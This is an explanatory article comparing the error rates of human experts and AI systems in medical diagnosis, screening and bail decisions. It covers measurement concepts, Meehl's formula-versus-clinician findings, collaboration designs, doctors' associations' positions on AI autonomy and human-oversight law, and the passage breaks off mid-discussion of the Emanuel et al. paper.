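# How reliable human experts and AI systems are in high-stakes judgement, and why combining them cannot guarantee success

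## How errors in expert and AI judgement are counted

Lives, liberty and large sums of money can depend on the decisions of doctors, judges, pilots and other experts, and a measurable share of those decisions are wrong. The artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now read medical scans or estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending also make errors. People who study experts and AI disagree about who should decide. Some would leave the final word with the expert, others would give the decision to whichever has the better record, and still others expect the best results from using both. A more sceptical position holds that no arrangement can guarantee success. All four positions rely on error rates, so it matters how researchers count errors.

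### Wrong judgements and bad outcomes

A judgement is high-stakes when a mistake can do serious harm that is difficult to undo. Many such judgements are hard to improve because feedback comes late or never. A radiologist who overlooks a small tumour may not hear of it if the patient falls ill two years later and goes to another hospital. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial.

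Even when the outcome is known, it is an unreliable guide to the quality of the judgement. Suppose a heart operation relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy, but kills 8% of the people who have it. A doctor who recommends it to a hundred suitable patients should expect about eight deaths, even if every recommendation is sound. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave this case to 20 students, who rated the doctor's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew the odds in both versions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online. FORRT's register of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

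Professionals also judge the same reasoning more harshly when the outcome is bad. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 doctors who supervise trainees in the Netherlands to mark trainees' reasoning in written cases. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia and never checked for a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions, in which the trainee's reasoning, including the oversight, was identical but the patient either recovered or came to harm. Supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25, below the Dutch pass mark of 6, when the patient came to harm.

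Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome." They also acknowledge that outcomes can help in judging a decision when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew, or when there are many similar decisions to compare. One death after the heart operation is weak evidence against a surgeon, but thirty deaths in a hundred operations, where eight are normal, would be strong evidence. Researchers therefore score experts and AI systems over many cases.

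### A thousand people, ten of them ill

In a group of 1,000 people, 10 have a disease, and an assessor (a doctor or an AI system) must flag them. The two possible errors are a miss, which is failing to flag an ill person, and a false alarm, which is flagging a healthy one. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the assessor flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the assessor does not flag.

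With a sensitivity of 80%, the assessor finds 8 of the 10 sick people and misses 2. With a specificity of 98%, the assessor clears about 970 of the 990 healthy people and raises about 20 false alarms. The assessor is right about roughly 978 of the 1,000 people, an accuracy of 97.8%. The table also includes a more cautious assessor who flags more people, and one who calls everyone healthy without examining them.

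| Assessor | Ill people found | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 98% | 8 | 2 | about 20 | 97.8% |
| Sensitivity 100%, specificity 95% | 10 | 0 | about 50 | about 95% |
| Calls everybody healthy | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99% |

Ranking the three by accuracy reverses their ranking by the number of ill people they find. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the condition, the easier it is to beat a model on accuracy by calling everyone low-risk. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine.

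One remedy is to state how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case, and to score assessors accordingly. Net benefit, the measure Van Calster and colleagues recommend, divides the number of false alarms by that ratio and subtracts the result from the number of cases found. At nine false alarms per case, the first assessor in the table scores 8 − 20/9, or about 5.8 per thousand people, and the cautious one scores 10 − 50/9, or about 4.4. At nineteen per case, the cautious one scores higher, at about 7.4 against 6.9. The one who calls everybody healthy scores zero at either ratio. Choosing the ratio is a medical and moral judgement, and competent people differ on it. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries about surgery for suspected ovarian cancer, their answers implied accepting anywhere from one and a half to nineteen unnecessary major operations per cancer.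 A single accuracy figure cannot rank two assessors because it does not show which ratio was chosen.

Sensitivity and specificity are limited because both start from people whose true state is already known, whereas a patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. Here the first assessor flags about 28 people and 8 of them are ill, so the chance that a flagged person is ill is about 29%, despite a specificity of 98%.

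Many AI systems, and some experts, give a probability rather than a yes or a no. An assessor is calibrated if 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, when each woman with cancer was compared with each woman without, ADNEX gave the woman with cancer the higher probability in 91% of the pairs. But its probabilities were too low, as there were 23% more cancers than they implied. Conversely, somebody who gives each of the 1,000 people a 1% chance of disease is perfectly calibrated but no help in telling who has it. Calibration is also an assumption in theorems about combining people and AI.

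### Bias and noise

Misses and false alarms describe errors in individual cases, while bias and noise describe patterns across cases. Bias is error that leans in one direction, as when a doctor regularly overestimates risk. Noise is scatter, as when the same case gets different answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, brought the term "noise" into wide use in the book *Noise* (2021).

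Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10. One assessor always answers 12, which is bias without noise. Another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, which is noise without bias, because the errors average to zero. Both are off by 2 every time. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the answers, which is 4 + 0 for the first assessor and 0 + 4 for the second. Noise alone can therefore make judgements as inaccurate as bias alone can.

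Noise can be large even among people whose job is to be consistent. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a digest of the book, cites a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Some noise arises because certain judges are harsher in general, and some because people disagree about particular cases, as when two insurance underwriters assess the same policy differently. One person's judgements can also vary, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

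Researchers can detect noise without knowing the right answer. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that if two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. But to find bias, or to count misses and false alarms, researchers need something to compare the answers with.

### Where the right answer comes from

Researchers score a judgement against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. This can be a biopsy result or a later event such as a heart attack, but in practice the standard is often less definitive. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, a review of AI systems that look for swelling of the optic nerve, found twelve studies in which eye specialists or other expert clinicians set the standard. Only one study used brain imaging or a direct measurement of the pressure inside the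 skull.

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) found much the same across 167 datasets of eye images. Experienced graders usually decided which answer counted as correct by looking at the same image the AI system was given. In 17% of the datasets, a single grader decided. Some of the single-grader studies got a second opinion only when the AI and the grader disagreed. For yes-or-no answers, this can raise the AI's score but never lower it, because the second opinion may turn an apparent AI error into a correct answer, while nobody rechecks the cases where both were wrong.

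Expert readings of chest X-rays are often the only standard available for counting errors, even though readers agree poorly with one another, according to *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021). Tissue samples are firmer evidence, but *Machine learning in GI endoscopy* (2020) points out that the sample may come from the wrong spot and that pathologists disagree about what they see.

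A study that uses expert opinion as the standard can show that an AI system agrees with experts, but not that it is better than they are. If the panel of experts is wrong about 5% of cases, a system that makes no mistakes scores 95%, while one that has learned to repeat the panel's mistakes could score 100%.

### Five ways to divide the work

Experts and AI can share a decision in several ways, and the error rate depends on the arrangement as much as on the expert and the AI. For example, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations and grouped the uses of AI into types.

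The baseline is one expert or several. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a meeting or another radiologist settles disagreements.

In the second arrangement, the AI software marks suspicious areas or displays a risk score while the radiologist reads the images, and the radiologist makes the decision.

The third uses AI as a second reader in place of one of the two radiologists, so the rule for handling disagreements is crucial. Most of the second-reader studies in the review sent disagreements to another radiologist. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) also tested a narrower version, in which the AI's reading counts only if it and the first radiologist agree that the woman needs no further tests. A cruder rule recalls every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flags. In a German simulation that Sossavi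 and colleagues include, this rule found as many cancers per thousand women as ordinary double reading, but it would have recalled up to 25% of the women instead of 13%.

Fourth, the AI can sort the cases. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022) describes a version in which the AI decides the cases with very low or very high scores and a radiologist reads those in between. In a Swedish randomised trial in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI score determined whether a second did too. The difference matters for safety because in the first version no radiologist sees the cases the AI decides, so none can catch a cancer it misses.

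The last arrangement is AI alone, with no human reader. Four of the 13 studies measured it as a benchmark.

The second, third and fourth are combined processes: both a person and an AI system affect the decision.

### Better than whom?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation from complementarity, which it calls synergy. Augmentation means that a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. Complementarity means that they do better together than either does alone.

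A set of experiments in which people saw an AI prediction before they answered shows the difference between augmentation and complementarity. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This is augmentation, because people did better with the AI than without it, but a manager who cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI by itself. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. This is complementarity, because the combination was more accurate than either alone.

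Across 106 experiments, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average and fell short of the better party by 0.23. In the same team's newer survey of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the corresponding figures were 0.53 and 0.35. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for that survey, with only small human checks, so the exact values deserve some caution. Only 171 of its 1,955 measured effects came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show at most augmentation, meaning that the combination beat people alone.

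### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Disputes about whether an arrangement is safe often depend on what people mean by a guarantee. In the strictest sense, it means that the process never makes an error. In the example of 1,000 people, the process would have to flag all 10 ill people and none of the 990 healthy people, and be equally accurate for every later group. If the available information does not settle who is ill, some errors are unavoidable, so nobody can guarantee this.

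A guarantee can also be comparative, meaning that the combined process will never do worse than either party alone. Such a guarantee can hold however good or bad the parties are. If a doctor misses 2 of the 10 ill people and an AI system misses 3, a process that misses 2 meets the guarantee for misses. The guarantee is stricter if "never" refers to each case rather than to the average. The process must then be right whenever either party is right, which means settling every disagreement in favour of the correct side. Recalling anyone whom either party flags achieves this for misses but not for false alarms, because the process then repeats every false alarm that either party makes.

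Engineers and regulators more often use a third meaning, that errors will stay below a stated rate, such as one miss in ten ill people. Supporting such a claim requires a defined population and enough cases. Sossavi and colleagues required at least 10,000 screening examinations for most of the studies they admitted. At the usual frequency of breast cancer, that many examinations include about 50 cancers. This is enough to estimate the share of examinations in which a programme detects cancer to within 0.14 percentage points, but the share of cancers it misses remains much less certain. If a process finds 40 of the 50 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%.

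## The case for leaving the final decision to experts

People who want experts to keep the final decision can still accept AI as an aid, such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, or an AI second reader whose disagreements go to a radiologist. They oppose letting AI decide alone, whether for every patient or only for those it has sorted as low-risk. Two doctors' associations published new statements of this view in the summer of 2026.

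### What the doctors propose

That August, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in the United States, set out its position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It expects doctors' tasks to change and does not want to preserve all of them. Doctors would keep five responsibilities: maintaining patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing technology and training their successors. Clinical judgement here means weighing evidence and competing risks, then making a decision that suits the particular patient. Some work could pass to other staff, patients or machines, and doctors would help decide what to hand over.

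The AMA's delegates had taken a firmer line in June, adopting the principle that AI should assist and should not decide autonomously. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that they also told the association to press for laws that would put autonomous tools for diagnosis or prescribing under the direction of the treating doctor. In an interview for Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether anybody with chest pain would really want a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to treat them in an emergency room. He was also responding to an article in the medical journal JAMA, in which Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue that autonomous AI will soon be better than doctors at many medical tasks.

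The American College of Physicians (ACP), an association of specialists in internal medicine, takes a similar position. ACP (2024) held that AI should not replace doctors' decision-making, and the college's ethics paper of August 2026 upholds this. But according to epocrates' summary, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the college allows autonomous AI to make simple, low-risk decisions in rare cases, as long as a clinician can always step in. The college also worries that doctors who rely on AI may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong (deskilling).

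Robert Wachter holds the view with more reservations. He chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and wrote *A Giant Leap* (2026), a book about AI in health care. In an interview for KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), he said he could not foresee AI deciding whether a cancer patient should start chemotherapy or have surgery. High-stakes decisions seem to him fundamentally human "for now". Yet he told the health-policy podcast Tradeoffs (2026) that he expects AI to take over the daily management of cholesterol, diabetes and blood pressure, perhaps with a doctor in reserve for complicated patients. He draws an analogy with Waymo, whose self-driving cars covered millions of miles with a person watching from the driver's seat before the company removed that person. By that analogy, experts could give up control of one kind of decision at a time,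 once there is enough evidence.

Wachter also acknowledges that his profession has an interest in the outcome. He told KevinMD that doctors are "rooting for the humans because we are them", which he calls a bias that needs testing. The AMA and the ACP have the same interest. Their arguments may still be right, but each needs supporting evidence.

### Facts that never enter the record

An AI system that works from a medical record has only what somebody thought worth writing down. A doctor in the room may also notice that the patient has started to limp, or that he looks at his wife before answering a question about alcohol.

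The argument has some theoretical support. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas and found that the formulas generally did at least as well. Recht (2025) defends that finding in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* but points out that it holds only when there are few possible outcomes and the data are machine-readable. The second condition fails if, for example, an important fact is a limp that nobody recorded.

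However, machines can now read much more than older software, which could do little with a doctor's written notes. Wachter gives the example of describing a patient to a language model as he would to a colleague: an 82-year-old with a blood clot in the lung, a bleed in the gut three years ago, poor kidney function and a weight of 243 pounds. He says its answer is not very different from a colleague's. Hospitals also use AI "scribes", which record the conversation between doctor and patient and turn it into notes. Somebody still has to notice a limp or ask about alcohol, so the doctor is still needed as an observer, but she could type in what she learned and leave the AI to weigh it.

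Experts can also see things that ought not to affect the decision. Wachter cites an Atlanta study in which white emergency patients got more pain medicine than Black patients with the same fracture. He acknowledges that an AI system can learn the same bias from records of such treatment, but thinks AI tools have more potential than people to find and reduce it. Researchers therefore need to measure whether the additional facts help experts more than they mislead them, by comparing an expert who has seen the patient with an AI system that has only the record.

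### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example of a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. As the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* retells it, a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the movies, but the clinician knows that he has recently broken his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs. Meehl used the example in his 1954 book and returned to it in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*

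The example shows a weakness of rules built on past cases. Rare events hardly appear in the data, so these rules cannot allow for them, but a person can tell without any data that a man with his leg in plaster will probably stay at home.

Meehl did not think the broken-leg example gave clinicians much freedom to overrule a formula. A broken leg is easy to verify and makes the outcome almost certain. Clinicians seldom have such decisive evidence, and if they overrule the formula on every hunch, they will introduce more errors than they correct.

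An expert can catch most of an AI system's mistakes and still make the results worse. Suppose a system answers yes or no in 100 cases and gets 90 right. An expert reviews them all and overrides 20, giving the opposite answer each time. Eight of those 20 answers were wrong, so she corrects eight of the system's ten mistakes. But the other 12 were right, so she also introduces 12 new errors. The final score is 86 out of 100, lower than the system's 90. If all errors count equally, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden answers were wrong.

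But the eight corrections might be tumours that the system had missed, and the 12 new errors might be unnecessary biopsies. If finding one more case is worth nine false alarms, the ratio used earlier, then finding eight more tumours would justify up to 72 unnecessary biopsies, far more than 12. Overriding the system is therefore easier to justify when the expert is looking for one serious kind of error than when she is trying to improve accuracy in general.

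Meehl's book includes an early test of experts who could see a formula's answer, which Pollock describes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Graduate students working as counsellors predicted other students' grades. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than a statistical equation, and three were more accurate, though not by a significant margin. When the counsellors knew the equation's prediction, their own still tended to be less accurate than the equation, a result of borderline statistical significance. Using the statistical table helped the weak predictors do as well as the good ones, but the counsellors' adjustments to the equation's predictions probably reduced accuracy.

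The study is small and old, and today's systems can use information that Meehl's formulas could not. A formula with three inputs cannot take a broken leg into account, but anyone can tell a language model about one. The argument is therefore strongest for facts that nobody thinks to mention until an expert sees that they matter. A hospital could apply Meehl's distinction by letting doctors override the AI freely when they can point to a fact it did not have, and asking for a second opinion when they cannot.

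### When intuition deserves trust

Experts often cannot point to a fact that supports their judgement. An experienced nurse may feel that a baby is getting ill before any test shows it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when such feelings are worth trusting. Kahneman, a co-author of *Noise*, had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others who make good decisions very quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions.

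Reliable expert judgement depends on two conditions. The first is a regular environment, in which the signs an expert can observe have a stable connection with what happens next. Individual outcomes can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, the odds are stable, although good players lose many hands. The second condition is long practice with prompt and clear feedback, so that the expert can learn those connections. An expert's confidence does not show that these conditions are met, because people can feel just as sure where there is nothing to learn.

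Anaesthetists meet both conditions for much of their work. The body responds fairly predictably to anaesthetic drugs, and if a dose is too large, the monitor shows blood pressure falling within minutes. An anaesthetist gets such feedback all day, so her sense that a patient is about to deteriorate deserves attention. There is less reason to trust her hunch about his memory six months later, because by then somebody else is looking after him and she may never hear how he is.

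A judge who sets bail is in a much worse position. He has to predict from a short hearing whether a defendant will return to court or commit another crime, and what he sees there is only loosely related to what the defendant does weeks later. He gets no feedback on the people he detained, and if someone he released disappears, a different judge may hear about it months later. He could decide thousands of cases without learning which defendants he misreads, so experience alone is no reason to trust his intuition.

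Experts who pass the test are not necessarily better than a machine, because regular environments with clear feedback also produce good data for training AI. Kahneman and Klein noted that algorithms do well when the signs are weak, because they apply them more consistently than people do, and when the signs are very reliable, because they don't have lapses of attention. Researchers can use the test to identify experts whose intuition is worth hearing, but they need to compare the experts' error rates with the AI system's to decide whether that intuition should overrule it.

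### Choosing a treatment

Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia, accepts that AI is approaching doctors' accuracy in diagnosis and sometimes exceeding it. His case in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* is based on what he calls management reasoning, deciding what to do once the diagnosis is known.

Parsons imagines two men of 68, Marcus and Tomás, with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of incontinence and changes in sexual function, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. Parsons cites a study that followed more than 82,000 men with early prostate cancer for 15 years. Fewer than 3 in 100 died of it, whichever course they took, but the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in men who chose monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer,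 so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate danger, and he has seen radiation leave a friend much diminished. His doctor recommends monitoring, and he is relieved.

Identical biopsies have led to different decisions, both reasonable. A diagnosis can be checked against a biopsy, but no test result can show which treatment was correct. An AI system's record in diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of how well it would advise Marcus or Tomás. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP's ethics paper makes the related claim that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values as they develop over time.

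But the values that matter are the patient's, and the doctor has to discover them. Parsons's examples assume a doctor who has known the patient for years, and he cites no trial in which doctors and AI systems advised the same patients about treatment. Many patients see a doctor they don't know. Wachter points out that Americans without good insurance often cannot get an appointment with a regular doctor and end up in the emergency room. Doctors' own values can also affect their advice. Clinicians who disagree about how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to find one ovarian cancer would advise the same woman differently, for reasons unrelated to her.

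An AI system's recommendations also contain value judgements, and the patient may not know who made them. Wachter gives the example of a new Alzheimer's drug that might cost $50,000, delay the disease by three months and carry a 1% risk of bleeding in the brain. Before a system can recommend for or against the drug, someone, perhaps a hospital or an insurer, has to decide whether the delay is worth the money and the risk. A doctor with the final say can depart from the recommendation when it does not suit the patient, although she may work for the same hospital and be under the same financial pressure. The argument from values most directly supports giving the final decision to the patient. It supports the doctor's role as an adviser if she understands the patient better than the AI system does.

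Wachter ends his book with a story that separates the doctor's role from the decision even more clearly. The Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* (2026), an account of a talk, recounts how he treated a young woman with severe autism who was in hospital with pneumonia. He thinks AI could probably have handled the diagnosis and treatment. The patient blew kisses to the staff as she recovered, and he considers the relationship with her and her mother irreplaceable. That relationship is a good reason to have people at the bedside, even if AI chooses the treatment.

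### Who answers for the decision

Utah has waived some of its rules for a year so that an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions without a doctor making the decision. Whyte objected in an interview with Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as the right answer. As safeguards, doctors review the output for the first 250 patients and the system refers complex cases to clinicians, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, so a patient harmed by a bad renewal might struggle to hold anyone accountable. Wachter told Tradeoffs that "we don't know who to sue" if no doctor signs the note.

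Accountability has value apart from accuracy. A harmed patient can ask the doctor for an explanation, complain to the licensing board, and seek compensation, but no one can discipline a piece of software.

Yet making someone responsible for a decision does not guarantee fewer errors. If an AI system misses 3 of 10 ill people and a doctor signs every report unchanged, those 3 are still missed, even though the patients can sue the doctor. The threat of a lawsuit may make her check more carefully, but that helps only if she is able to find the errors. Wachter himself, writing with Adler-Milstein and Redelmeier in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), warns against relying on doctors' watchfulness to keep AI safe. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors think that AI assistance can place an "almost superhuman" burden on doctors, according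 to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Doctors may then take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

The responsible party also doesn't have to be the person who makes the decision. The AMA's own policy requires developers of autonomous medical AI to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, as Robeznieks explains in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*. The company IDx accepted this liability for a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review. Its founder, Michael Abramoff, argues that anyone who claims a machine does a specialist's work must also take on a specialist's liability. Utah could have required Doctronic to accept the same liability.

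The law professor Nicholson Price proposes changing doctors' role in stages, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). For now, he thinks hospitals that keep clinicians in charge of AI should give them limited, clearly defined duties, along with training and support. Eventually, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that can work without constant supervision.

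### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in medicine, courts and hiring. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

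Article 14 of the EU AI Act is weaker than the principle that an expert should make every final decision. For most systems it covers, a person must be able to intervene but doesn't have to approve each result. It is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, where two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

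These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

American states have written narrower rules, often about insurance. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which passed in 2025 and took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal to pay for care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, so an algorithm cannot make such a refusal by itself. Applying the rule only to refusals makes sense if a wrongful refusal can deprive a patient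 of necessary treatment while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money.

Neither Article 14 nor the Arizona law requires anyone to show that decisions are more accurate after a person has reviewed them.

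## The case for letting the more accurate system decide alone

Supporters of this view judge a way of making decisions by its errors. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than a doctor or a judge, they would let that person overrule it only if the overrides reduced the mistakes further. The argument is much older than today's AI, and for decades it was about short formulas that anybody could work out on paper.

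### Formulas against clinicians

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, sometimes with colleagues, and forms a judgement. In the mechanical method, someone puts the facts into an equation or follows a fixed procedure. A parole officer uses the clinical method when she reads a prisoner's file and forms an opinion, and the mechanical method when she adds up points for age and past convictions.

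Meehl's 1954 book drew on about twenty studies, and in all but one, the formula was at least roughly as accurate as the clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By the count most favourable to formulas, they were clearly more accurate in about 64 studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 or so were close to ties. Other ways of scoring the studies lowered the share clearly favouring formulas from 47% to 33% and raised the share clearly favouring clinicians from 6% to 16%.

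The usual summary, that formulas beat experts, is a little too strong, because in about half the studies the two performed similarly. In those cases the formula can still be the better choice because it costs less than an expert's time, but there is no reason to expect it to make fewer errors.

In most of the eight studies in which clinicians were more accurate than the formula, they had more information than it did. This fits the argument that experts are valuable because they notice things nobody writes down. But clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview.

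### How a formula can beat the expert it copies

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes described studies in which researchers fitted an equation to an expert's recorded predictions for many cases, without using the true outcomes. Although the equation was built only to imitate the expert's predictions, it was usually more accurate than the expert.

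In one dataset, judges at the University of Illinois predicted graduate students' grades from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Equations fitted to the same judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades.

The explanation is noise. A judge has a policy, such as giving a lot of weight to test scores and less to earlier grades, but he doesn't apply it in quite the same way each time. He may be tired, or he may have just read an unusually good application. The equation keeps his policy and drops the variation, so it gives the same answer to the same case. If the variation has nothing to do with how the students turn out, the following holds:

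expert's correlation with the outcome = model's correlation with the outcome × expert's correlation with the model

Suppose a model of an expert has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and the expert's judgements have a correlation of 0.8 with the model. If his departures from the model are random, his correlation with the outcome is only 0.4. He can do better than the model if some of those departures reflect real knowledge, as when he hears about a broken leg that the model doesn't take into account.

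Dawes also described a rule in which researchers put the facts on a common scale and gave each one the same weight. In the Illinois data this rule reached 0.60, better than both the judges and the models of them. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter but poor at combining them. On that view, an expert should help design the formula but not interfere with it afterwards.

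An equation that copies an expert keeps his bias along with his policy. Developers can avoid this by fitting the system to what happened to people instead, but for some decisions they have only half of that information.

### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines about 758,000 New York City cases in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges released roughly 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of failure to appear. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, record and age, then tested it on cases not used in training.

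The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released did not return to court. When the team simulated jailing defendants in order of predicted risk, failures to appear fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

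These figures depend on how some defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if the algorithm had released them, which nobody could observe. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judges' own decisions determine which outcomes enter the data. It could make the algorithm look better than it is. For example, a judge may have jailed a man because he was threatening a witness in the corridor, while the data show only that he had a short criminal record, like many harmless people whom judges released.

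The team got around this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Chance largely determines which judge hears which case, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 free, as many as the strict judge released. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they don't have to guess at any outcome. If 12 of the algorithm's 80 failed to appear, against 14 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

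The algorithm chose better in this comparison. Strict judges had jailed additional defendants from the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. The team also built a model of the judges' decisions, much as in the studies Dawes described. It too did better than the judges, so the other things influencing them in the courtroom seem to have been mostly noise.

But the comparison tests only whether the algorithm is better at choosing additional people to jail. The larger figures hold only if it is also right about people whom every judge might have jailed. The team assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. When it tested the assumption by treating them as more dangerous, the gains shrank but did not disappear. The study is strong evidence that the judges ranked defendants badly, and weaker evidence for the exact size of the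 improvement. It was also a simulation, so it could not show how defendants, lawyers or police would react if a court let an algorithm decide.

### The argument moves to medicine

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla apply this reasoning to doctors. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow there. The paper's conclusion depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

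They hold that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five "cognitive" tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Many of their examples compare AI with doctors on diagnosis, but Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) also describes a 2023 randomised trial of a voice-based AI that helped patients with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients using the AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial involved real patients, but only 16 in each group.

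The essay then predicts that the gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose some of their skill.

Emanuel and colleagues argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person makes the results worse. They cite the review of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, in which combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. Similarly, in chess, a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone for years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but by 2017 computers were better without human help.

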